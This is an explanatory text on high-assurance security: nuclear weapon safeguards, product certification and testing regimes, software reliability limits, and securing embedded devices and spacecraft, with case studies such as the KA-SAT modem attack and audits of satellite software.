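Logging records what people do, so that others can catch misuse or at least work out the damage. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, searched the FBI's computer system for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The system recorded the searches, but nobody looked at the records. Logs also need protection from administrators, who could erase them. A good way to protect them is to send them through a data diode to a machine that a separate team runs.

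### Nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapon designers call their goal "always/never". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise, whether because of an accident, a thief or a disobedient officer.

Making a weapon harder to arm by mistake can also make it less likely to work when needed. Suppose a weapon has one switch that wrongly closes one time in 1,000 and wrongly stays open one time in 100. If a second, independent switch with the same failure rates must also close, the chance of wrongly arming the weapon falls to one in a million, but the chance that it fails when needed rises from 1% to about 2%. Armed forces that worried mostly about weapons failing when needed resisted extra locks.

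The physicist Harold Agnew recalled visiting a NATO base around 1960 and seeing German aircraft, armed with American nuclear bombs, guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. The soldier probably could not have stopped the pilots from leaving. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, which are coded locks built into the weapon, for American nuclear weapons in NATO's European forces. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. If the code had six digits and the lock allowed ten attempts, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

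The lock protects against a whole crew deciding to act together, because the crew does not have the code until someone higher up sends it. A two-person rule cannot protect against this.

Two-person control covers the rest of the weapon's life. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile's underground control centre, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally, a pair in another centre must do the same before the missile launches.

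Several lapses are on record:

- **The launch code.** Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros until 1977, so that it could not delay a launch. The air force later told Congress that it had never used such a code.
- **The missing warheads.** In August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake. The crews that moved, loaded and flew the missiles all failed to catch the error. A navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which were harmless. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised what had happened.
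- **The open door.** The air force punished launch officers in 2013 for leaving the blast door of a control centre open while one of the two crew members slept.
- **The bicycle lock.** The BBC reported in 2007 that, until 1998, Britain's air force had armed its nuclear bombs by opening a panel and turning a key like one for a bicycle lock. The bombs had no coded lock. Papers from the 1960s show the Royal Navy resisting such locks for its own missiles, partly because they implied that officers might disobey orders.

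### Does vetting make people careless?

The navy's objection shows how trust in vetted people can become a reason not to check them. The FBI made a similar mistake with Hanssen. It knew a spy was passing secrets to Moscow but assumed he worked at the CIA, and for several years it investigated an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley. Hanssen never took a lie-detector test at the FBI.

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure, because each new guard is another possible traitor and people take less care when they think someone else will catch the mistake. The Minot incident fits the second reason, since every crew could assume that the previous one had checked. But it doesn't show that one crew would have done better than several. An added check is more useful if it doesn't depend on earlier ones. For example, a navigator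 who has to read out each warhead's serial number can't rely on the loading crew's word.

Secrecy makes carelessness harder to correct. Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the eight zeros because the relevant records are classified. Vetting also creates sensitive records that can be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Those records would help a foreign intelligence service find people with debts or something to hide.

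The costs vary widely. A background investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs roughly $5,000 and can take months. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees, so a two-person rule there means paying for about five more. That is reasonable for a missile or a signing key but not for every file on an office network. Reproducible builds take effort to set up but then need little more than computer time. An organisation with a limited budget should therefore require two people to approve the few actions that could ruin it, such as releasing an update or exporting a key, and occasionally test the second person with a request they ought to refuse.

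## Certifying, testing and auditing high-assurance systems

A supplier may claim that its gateway has a verified core, vetted staff and a clean build process, but few buyers can check all of this themselves. They rely mostly on certificates, for which an examiner compares the product with a published standard, and on tests, in which someone runs or attacks the product. Both can be good evidence, but often for a narrower claim than the supplier's.

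### The Orange Book's classes

The US government published the Orange Book in 1983 and used it to grade computer systems from D to A1. Each class added requirements to those of the class below it.

| Class | Main additions |
|---|---|
| D | None; the system failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another |
| C2 | Individual log-ins and a record of what each user did |
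| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules like Bell-LaPadula's |
| B2 | A mathematical model of the security rules; a search for covert channels |
| B3 | A trusted computing base small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, and a proof that it obeys the model |

A1 required the same security features as B3 but more assurance. Its proof covered only the design, and examiners accepted a less formal argument that the code matched the design, so seL4's proof goes further than A1 did. A1 also required at least three people to spend at least 50 hours each testing the system. That is a serious examination, but an intelligence agency could spend far longer.

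Only a handful of systems ever earned A1. The computer maker DEC built a kernel to meet that standard but cancelled the product in 1990, largely because too few customers wanted it.

A security rating applied only to the configuration that the examiners had evaluated. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995 as a machine with no network connection, so the rating no longer applied once an office connected the machine to a network.

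### The Common Criteria's levels

The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterparts. By July 2025, 35 countries belonged to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, according to the Pentagon inspector general's report *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025).

The maker first writes a security target, which names the product and version, the threats it should resist and the conditions it needs. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes only how thorough the check was, so two products at EAL4 may defend against quite different threats.

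| Level | Main additional evidence | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Description of the product's interfaces; the laboratory's own tests | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design; the maker's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Broader tests; controls on the place of development | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design; source code | Enhanced basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a notation with defined rules | Moderate |
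| EAL6 | Mathematical model of the security rules | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and proof of the main design | High |

The words in the last column come from a points system. Examiners score each possible attack by adding up points for the time it takes and the skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Suppose an attack needs one expert (6 points), two months (7), some restricted documents (3), easy access to the product (1) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 21. An EAL5 product only has to resist attacks that score up to 19, so it can be certified with this weakness. At EAL6 and EAL7 the limit is 24, so the product would fail.

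An attack by a team with several kinds of expert (8 points) working for more than six months (19) scores 27 before counting equipment. No level requires a product to resist such an attack, although a determined state could easily fund one.

A certificate also applies only under the conditions in its security target. Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against requirements written for an organisation whose users are not hostile. The Dutch company Fox-IT has an EAL7 certificate for a data diode. This level is possible partly because a one-way light path is so simple. But the certificate covers the diode's hardware, not the helper computers on either side, which run much more code.

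### Rules for aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, dates from 2011. It sorts software by the worst result of a failure, from level A (a crash) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D only 26. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose software lets an engine reverse its thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test makes both conditions true, a second makes only the first true, and a third only the second. With ten such conditions, 11 tests can be enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

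These rules address faults, not attackers. Engineers must test abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, but they don't have to search for inputs that an expert attacker would design. A separate standard, DO-326A, covers deliberate interference. DO-178C also gives limited protection against bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings, as it was designed to do.

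Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. But meeting level A doesn't establish a failure rate for the software, because nobody has a practical way to measure one so low.

### How much failure-free running can prove

Suppose a program fails at random λ times an hour on average. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours, a tester needs a run so long that a program with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

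e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 340,000 years, all without a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut it to 34 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They chose a target of one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single copy of a program would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

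One shortcut is to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as engineers fix it. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 33 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that if two versions failed together once in 100,000 hours, a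 year of testing would probably not reveal it.

Engineers can justify more modest reliability claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that they can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which ten copies running at once can complete in four months.

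Even 3 billion hours of testing would give little assurance against an attacker, because a failure rate depends on which inputs arrive. If q(x) is the chance that the next input is x, the chance of failure is the sum of q(x) over all the inputs that make the program fail. Testing estimates that sum for normal use. An attacker who knows one bad input sends it every time, which raises both its q(x) and the chance of failure to 1. Random testing is unlikely to find a rare bad input before an attacker does, so security testers have to search for such inputs deliberately.

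### Attacks on American weapon systems

The Pentagon has had its own testers attack new weapon systems for years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the results for selected systems tested between 2012 and 2017. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) concludes that nearly all the major systems given operational tests in those years had vulnerabilities that could stop them from carrying out their missions.

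In one test, a team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found software that still had its factory password, which they looked up on the internet. One team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

The operators often didn't notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. A third team forced a system to restart, and its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

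In one system, the programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in a previous assessment, and testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

These are the most striking cases from a review that does not name the systems or count how often each problem occurred. Some programmes did better, and one kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access. The systems were still in development, so their makers could fix flaws before the systems were used in combat.

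But the tests were less demanding than a war would be. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They generally did not attack industrial control equipment, and in one case they could not attack the contractor's network, which the weapon used.

A short test that fails to find a way in is weak evidence of security. Suppose a flaw takes a skilled tester 500 hours to find on average, and the search is equally likely to succeed in any hour. A 41-hour test will miss it 92% of the time. Ten attackers who work on it for a year will almost certainly find it.

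Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The testers and the NSA replied that a real enemy doesn't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information makes up for some of the difference. The officials' objection would be fair if the testers had needed secret design documents to get in, but it is much weaker when they got in with a factory password.

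### Results since 2018

In a 2021 follow-up, the same auditors found that three of the five weapon contracts they examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A contractor has little reason to build protection that the contract doesn't require, and the Pentagon may have to pay extra to add it later.

The Pentagon has since made its policy stricter and now requires cyber testing during the development of all its systems, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Pentagon was also designing scorecards to help troops understand where their weapons are vulnerable.

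Testers from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found military networks harder to breach in 2018, but the office estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers' abilities (Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*). In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that fairly simple attacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. This matters for isolated systems too, because a system that its owner calls air-gapped may still have a radio receiver.

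DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses whether 12 systems could survive the threats they were likely to face. Six could, two could in part and four could not, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had passed.

The rise from 30% to 50% may be due to chance. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more passes out of 12 would happen about one year in eight. The verdicts also cover missiles, jamming and other threats besides hacking, and the office judges different systems each year.

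DOT&E rated the testing as fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. The limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses in its own operations would keep working under a cyber attack.

*Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) that covers 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, attributes the Pentagon's limited ability to imitate a hostile state's hackers to a long-standing lack of staff and money. Outsiders have a harder time following the results because the office removed the links to its annual reports. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, has archived 25 years of them.

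### Who pays the examiner?

Makers usually choose and pay the laboratories that examine their products, and a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. In the American Common Criteria scheme, the maker picks one of nine laboratories and works closely with it to decide which features to test. A device that serves as both a router and a remote-access gateway may receive a certificate after being tested for only one of these uses.

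DoD OIG traces what happened with two products from the software company Ivanti, one of which lets staff connect to a network from outside:

1. In October 2023, the laboratory searched public records for known flaws in the products. It finished its evaluation reports in December.
2. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two zero-days. Three more flaws followed by 8 February.
3. On 6 February, the laboratory searched again and did some limited retesting with Ivanti's patches installed. Attackers had already found ways around Ivanti's earlier fixes.
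4. Ivanti disclosed the fifth flaw two days later, and released replacement patches on 8 and 14 February.
5. On 23 February, the scheme certified both products. Its officials said they didn't know about the fifth flaw or why Ivanti had replaced the patches.

Both products were still on the approved list in July 2025, more than a year after the auditors raised the problem. Officials said no policy allowed them to remove a product because of new flaws. Yet under the scheme's manual, the director was to withdraw a certificate if evidence conclusively showed that a product no longer met the criteria. By the time of the final report, the NSA, which runs the scheme, had carried out one of the auditors' six recommendations, and the auditors were satisfied with its plans for four others.

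Defenders of letting makers pay for evaluation point out that somebody has to pay, and that a government body accredits the laboratories and reviews their reports. Government examiners did most of the evaluation under the Orange Book, and they were so slow that a product could be out of date before it received its grade. These are good reasons to let makers pay, but not to let them leave a product's main functions out of the evaluation. The government could also assign the laboratory, so that a strict laboratory would not lose business.

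Another criticism is that a certificate covers only one version of a product, so an owner may have to choose between keeping the certified version and patching a known hole. The Common Criteria let a maker document small changes without repeating the whole evaluation. This helps with a narrow fix to a simple device, but it is less convincing for a product that changes every month, where the buyer is in practice relying on the maker's habits.

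Critics also complain that paperwork replaces attack testing. Officials at one Pentagon agency told GAO that their systems were secure and offered a list of security controls as evidence, with no test results. One of the weapons under review would have met a checklist requirement to give ordinary users fewer rights than administrators. But it sent passwords internally without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

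The assessors may not be properly checked either. Petersen (2025), in *DOD OIG Flags Deficiencies in C3PAO Authorization Process*, reports flaws in how the Pentagon's programme authorises the companies that assess its contractors' security, including failures to verify professional certification.

Documents still provide evidence that a short attack can't. Someone who reads the design may spot a missing check in a part that the testers never reached, and a maker needs good build records to show that a program came from its source code. Testers can also use the documents to plan a harder attack, as the red team in DARPA's helicopter trials could.

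### Checking a supplier's claim

If a supplier describes its gateway as "certified to EAL4 and red-team tested", the buyer should first ask what kind of attacker the examiners and testers assumed. EAL4 means resistance to an attacker of "enhanced basic" ability, which may be enough for a factory worried about criminals but not for a network that a foreign intelligence service wants to enter.

The buyer needs to know which configuration was certified. The security target lists the version, the hardware, the functions tested and the conditions assumed. If remote administration was switched off in the certified version, the certificate doesn't cover the product with it switched on. The supplier should be able to explain what it retested after later patches.

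A buyer also needs to know who did the testing, who paid them and what they were allowed to attack. A useful test report gives the number of testers, the hours they worked, the documents they had and everything that was off-limits. If the testers could not attack the update server, the test provides no evidence about its security. The buyer can ask to speak to the testers without the supplier present.

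Finally, the buyer should ask what the testers found and what the supplier fixed. A test with no findings may mean that the product is excellent or that the testers barely looked. Knowing how much time and access the testers had will help the buyer tell which. For each flaw found, the supplier should give the date it was fixed and the name of someone outside the company who retried the attack and failed.

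## Securing embedded devices and spacecraft that are hard to reach

A certificate describes a product as the examiners saw it, but some products then have to run for decades where nobody can visit them. Many are embedded devices, which are computers built into other equipment, such as pumps, pacemakers and satellites. In 2023, a memory chip failed on Voyager 1, a space probe NASA launched in 1977. Engineers repaired the probe the next year by sending commands that moved the affected code to other parts of its memory. Each command took about 22.5 hours to arrive.

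Voyager's operators can rewrite its memory by sending it commands, and an attacker who could send the same commands could do so too. The owner of a remote device therefore needs a way to change its software that nobody else can use and that still works after the owner makes a mistake.

### Secure boot

Secure boot makes a device run only software that its maker or owner has signed. It depends on a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that nobody can change after manufacture and that holds a public key for checking signatures. When the device is switched on:

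1. Code in permanent memory checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that starts the rest of the software.
2. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system.
3. The operating system runs and checks the applications.

A device's permanent code has to be correct before the device ships. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of several generations of iPhone, and Apple could not fix it in phones it had already sold.

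The signing key is another weak point. An owner who loses it can never update the device again, and a thief who copies it can sign malware. The chip should therefore hold several public keys and offer a way to cancel one, and the owner should store the matching private keys in different places. Some makers also ship computers that rely on test keys. In 2024 the security company Binarly found hundreds of such models. The keys had names such as "DO NOT TRUST", and one had leaked online.

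Secure boot checks a program only when it starts. If the program has a vulnerability, an attacker can still take it over while it runs.

### Updates with a fallback image

In November 1982 NASA sent new battery-charging software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The upload overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never heard from it again.

A device can survive a bad update if it keeps two copies of its software, called images:

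1. While image A runs, the device saves the update as image B and checks its signature and version number.
2. The device restarts from image B on trial.
3. If B passes its tests within a set time, B becomes the normal image.
4. If it doesn't, the device restarts from A.

The tests should include contacting the owner and receiving another update. Otherwise, a new image that runs a pump perfectly but breaks the radio would pass.

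The device also has to reject old images, because an attacker could reinstall a signed version with a known flaw. It can do this by storing the lowest version number it will accept and never lowering it. If it raises the number before B has passed its trial, it can't go back to A, and a bad update will disable it.

### Authenticated commands

Authentication proves who sent a command and that nobody has altered it. In a common method, the operator and the satellite share a secret key, k. To send command m, the operator adds a counter, n, and a tag:

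t = MAC(k, n, m)

Each command to the satellite carries a counter, n, and a tag computed from both the command and the counter with a message authentication code (MAC), a function that nobody can calculate without the key. The satellite calculates the tag itself and executes the command only if the two tags match and n is higher than in the last command it accepted. Without the counter, an attacker could record a genuine command to fire a thruster and send it again.

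Encryption alone does not protect commands from changes. Many ciphers encrypt a message by flipping some of its bits according to a secret stream, s:

c = m ⊕ s

If an attacker flips a pattern of bits, d, in the ciphertext c, the satellite computes (c ⊕ d) ⊕ s, which equals m ⊕ d. For example, if 0100 means "heater on" and 0101 means "heater off", an attacker can reverse the command by flipping the last bit, without knowing the key.

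Keys and counters can also lock the owner out. If radiation corrupts the stored key, the satellite will reject every genuine command, so the satellite needs protected spare copies of the key. A mission that lasts decades may need new keys, which the operator has to send by radio. *A Key-Update Mechanism for the Space Data Link Security Protocol* (Hülsing, Lange and Weber, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, adds the requirement that no command may read out a spacecraft's keys. A debugging command that returns any part of memory could easily break that rule.

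### Watchdogs and safe mode

A watchdog timer restarts a computer unless the software resets the timer regularly. One protected the Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997 by restarting its computer several times when a minor task kept blocking an urgent one. Engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate on Earth and sent a correction to the lander.

A watchdog timer will not catch a frozen main program if a separate routine keeps resetting the timer. It also cannot detect malware that resets the timer on schedule. If the fault returns after every restart, the device can restart forever, so it should enter a safe mode after a few attempts.

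In safe mode, a device runs only the functions it needs to keep working and be repaired. A satellite turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off its instruments and waits for commands. Other devices need different safe modes. A pacemaker, for example, cannot stop pacing the heart while it waits for repair.

If safe mode accepts commands without authentication, operators could still recover a satellite whose key is corrupted, but an attacker could also cause a fault, wait for safe mode and take control. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) prevents this by requiring missions that encrypt their main command link to at least authenticate commands on any backup link.

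### Why reliability does not provide security

Space engineers have good methods for keeping computers running. They install spare computers and chips that tolerate radiation, which can flip bits in memory. They may also store three copies of important data and use the value that at least two copies share. If each copy of a bit is wrong with an independent probability p, the vote is wrong with this probability:

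3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If each of three copies of the data independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion. But an attacker who can send a command to change the data changes all three copies, so they still agree and the vote does not detect the change.

A checksum is a short number calculated from a message and used to detect errors. A 16-bit checksum misses only about one random error in 65,536, but it doesn't stop forged commands, because the formula is public and an attacker can calculate the right checksum. NASA tells its missions to use a standard procedure that detects and resends lost commands, but warns that this procedure does not meet the agency's security requirement.

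Strict coding rules meant to make programs reliable also prevent some vulnerabilities. "The Power of Ten", published in 2006 by Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives ten rules for programs whose failure could be disastrous. For example, every loop must have a fixed limit, a program may not request more memory after it has started up, and each function must check the values it receives. Such rules help security because some faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, make a program both unreliable and vulnerable. But a programmer can follow all ten rules and still write a command that copies any data to any memory address. Engineers find such a command useful for repairs, but an attacker can use it too.

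Reliability and security can also conflict. A satellite that rejects every command it can't authenticate is better protected from attackers, but when damaged it may also reject commands meant to rescue it. NASA lets missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth reduce the protection on their radio link if encryption and authentication would be a significant burden and the threat is low.

### Three satellites and 19 developers

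Outsiders rarely see a satellite's software. Willbold, Schloegel and colleagues (2023), in *Space Odyssey*, persuaded three teams to share theirs and found 13 vulnerabilities.

| Satellite | Protection of commands | What an attacker could do with a command |
|---|---|---|
| ESTCube-1, a 10 cm Estonian cube | None | Read or write any part of memory |
| OPS-SAT, from the European Space Agency | Switched off on one of its radios | Replace the satellite's software |
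| Flying Laptop, from the University of Stuttgart | Encryption without authentication | Copy data to any part of memory, after getting past the encryption |

OPS-SAT's software included authentication, but a setting had disabled it when the developers built the program. The unprotected radio accepted more kinds of command than the protected one. The developers had put the most dangerous commands behind a switch, but anyone could turn it on by sending another command.

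OPS-SAT also ran outsiders' experiments on a separate computer. The flight computer treated commands from that computer like commands from the ground, so an attacker who took over the experiment computer could replace the flight software. A separation kernel would not have prevented this if its designer had allowed the same commands through.

Willbold and colleagues rebuilt the main computer of the satellite ESTCube-1 in their laboratory and attached a speaker. They sent the computer an exploit in the same way it would receive a radio command, and showed they had control by making it play a sound they had chosen. For the satellite OPS-SAT, they wrote software that imitated its unusual processor and took control of the simulated system too. They could only read the code of a third satellite, Flying Laptop, without testing attacks on it, so the evidence for its flaws is weaker.

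One of the flaws could affect many other satellites because it was in a free file-storage library that came with a developer kit used on more than 75 missions. The library's code had last changed in 2014. On OPS-SAT, an attacker could reach the flaw only through a debugging port on the satellite itself, but other satellites are at risk if they let operators rename files by radio.

Fixing such a flaw in orbit is slow. ESTCube-1's team said that uploading new software generally takes several days to a week. The link carries 9,600 bits a second, so a 1-megabyte image needs about 14 minutes of uninterrupted sending. But a satellite in low orbit passes over a ground station for only a few minutes at a time, and other traffic shares the link.

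The same researchers surveyed 19 satellite developers, who gave details of 17 satellites. Nine had some measure to stop outsiders from taking control, three had none, and the developers of the other five didn't know or wouldn't answer. Five of the nine relied at least partly on the secrecy of their protocol, the rules for how messages are laid out and exchanged.

Fourteen developers reported testing the parts of their software separately, but only two reported hiring or asking anyone to attack it. None had used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. One developer wrote, "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one."

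The study by Willbold and colleagues is much better evidence that serious flaws reach orbit, even with a major space agency involved, than of how common they are. The three satellites they examined came from teams willing to share their code, and none was a military or large commercial satellite. Their survey doesn't establish their conclusion that most small satellites in low orbit, outside the large constellations, do not protect their commands, since about half of the satellites surveyed reportedly had some protection. The survey was also small, covered only Europe and took four months of persuasion.

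Two later studies looked at how such software gets written. For *Unencrypted Flying Objects* (2025), McAmis, Haas and colleagues interviewed eight leaders of university satellite clubs. They note that small satellites often come from low-budget or amateur teams that don't consider security. For *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026), Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues ran automatic scanners on 126 public collections of satellite code. The scanners raised warnings widely but unevenly, and the researchers caution that these warnings do not show that anyone could exploit a flaw on a particular mission.

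### Obscurity and distance

Satellite developers long assumed that attackers would not know how a satellite worked and could not afford the equipment to reach it. Both assumptions once had some basis. Willbold and colleagues had to write an emulator for OPS-SAT's processor before they could test an attack, and an attacker faces the same work. The 17 satellites in their survey used eight different processor designs.

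Moritz Schloegel, one of the study's authors, says in CASA's *Satellite security lags decades behind the state of the art* that people can work out how an undocumented system operates by reverse engineering, which means studying the finished program. Small satellites increasingly share commercial parts and free software, so what an attacker learns from one may apply to many. *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform* says some commercial operators were wrong to rely on secret protocols. An operator can replace a stolen key, but changing a protocol in orbit means replacing much of the software that receives commands.

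Secrecy is still useful as an extra layer. NASA tells its missions to keep the exact patterns of critical commands confidential, in addition to encrypting the link.

Distance protects spacecraft less than it used to because ground stations have become cheap. Willbold and colleagues put the cost of a working station below $10,000, and companies such as Amazon rent out time on theirs. A rental company can check that a customer is entitled to contact a satellite, but an attacker with their own antenna bypasses that check.

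Cheap stations are a greater threat to satellites in low orbits, because signals weaken with distance. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, receives about a five-thousandth of the power that the same transmitter would deliver to a satellite 500 kilometres up. A spacecraft 2 million kilometres away receives about one 16-millionth. NASA's exception for deep space is therefore reasonable, but distance would not justify an exception for a university satellite in low orbit.

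### Attacking a satellite in orbit

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, the US Air Force and Space Force let five teams attack a real satellite in orbit. Earlier Hack-A-Sat contests had used simulated satellites on the ground, according to *These 3 teams just hacked a US Air Force satellite in space*. The target, Moonlighter, was about the size of a toaster. AFRL's *Hack-A-Sat's Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit* describes it as designed for hacking, with no engine, so that a mistake couldn't send it into another spacecraft.

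Seven of the nine challenges in the Hack-A-Sat final involved hacking the Moonlighter satellite itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force's first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023). According to the official Hack-A-Sat site, the organisers limited the final to five teams because Moonlighter made only a few passes during the contest. A real attacker also has to work in these short windows, but can keep trying for months.

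The contest showed that skilled outsiders can learn to attack a satellite in orbit without physical access to it. Owners can't use the results to estimate how likely an attack on an ordinary satellite is to succeed, because the organisers built the target to be hacked and chose the challenges.

### The attack on KA-SAT

The best-known attack on a satellite service didn't go through the satellite. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems lost their connection to KA-SAT, which provides internet access across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the attacker did it:

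1. The attacker used a misconfigured remote-access device to enter the network for managing the service.
2. From there, the attacker moved to the part that controls customers' modems.
3. The attacker sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to get online.

Meanwhile, other modems in Ukraine were flooding the network with traffic. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that officials later counted the events as two incidents. The outage also cut off remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems within five weeks.

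Viasat found no evidence that the attacker compromised the satellite or the ground equipment that supports it. The company has an interest in saying so, but government customers and aircraft on the same satellite kept their service, which fits its account. Viasat's first report on the attack was incomplete about the modems. The next day, the security company SentinelOne described AcidRain, a program that erases a modem's memory, and Viasat later confirmed that the attacker had used it.

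Better security on the satellite would not have prevented this. The modems were also remote embedded devices, and they carried out genuine commands from the network they trusted. The operator could have limited the damage by restricting such commands to a few hundred modems at a time and checking that those came back online before allowing more. Viasat says a factory reset restores an affected modem. If the modems had reset themselves after several hours offline, many customers might not have needed replacements.

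### Rules and audits

The main international standard for protecting the radio link comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), in which 11 space agencies agree on common protocols. CCSDS published the standard in 2015 and revised it in July 2022. It lets a mission choose authentication, encryption or both. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) describes a basic version that uses authentication for commands, and authentication with encryption for data that a satellite sends back.

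A contract that cites the standard should name the edition, because the ISO (2016) version is still officially current even though it predates the 2022 revision. The protocol protects only the messages on the space link (CCSDS, 2021), so an attacker who takes over the operator's computer can send the satellite malicious commands that are properly authenticated.

NASA's standard requires encryption from the operations centre to the spacecraft, although small, low-priority missions without engines may use authentication alone. Missions must also survive the loss of satellite navigation signals, report unexplained interference and train staff to recognise it. The standard cites NASA experiments on spacecraft at the end of their missions, which found that those without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable. NASA still listed the 2022 version as active in August 2026.

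Much of the other guidance is optional. NIST, the US standards agency, has published voluntary guides for ground stations and commercial satellites. NASA's 2023 guide to good security practice describes seven abilities an attacker might have, including defeating encryption and gaining physical access, according to Industrial Cyber's *NASA releases Space Security Best Practices Guide for mission cybersecurity*.

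The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) thinks NASA should make more of its spacecraft security guidance compulsory. GAO's *NASA Cybersecurity* (2024) found security requirements in all three spacecraft contracts it examined, even though the projects began before NASA first issued its security standard in 2019. But NASA's 2023 security guide was optional for its programmes. GAO asked for a plan, with dates, to add the essential protections to NASA's purchasing rules. NASA agreed to update the rules but refused to set dates.

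The rules changed little in 2025 and 2026, but GAO's list of open recommendations for NASA grew. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) examined four systems from two major NASA projects against NIST's seven steps for managing risk. NASA had carried out every step at least partly but had no approved agency-wide risk assessment. It disagreed that it needed one, citing a dashboard that shows risks almost in real time. All 16 of GAO's recommendations were still open when it updated the list in 2026. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 30 open recommendations for NASA's chief information officer that January, including the one on the plan for spacecraft.

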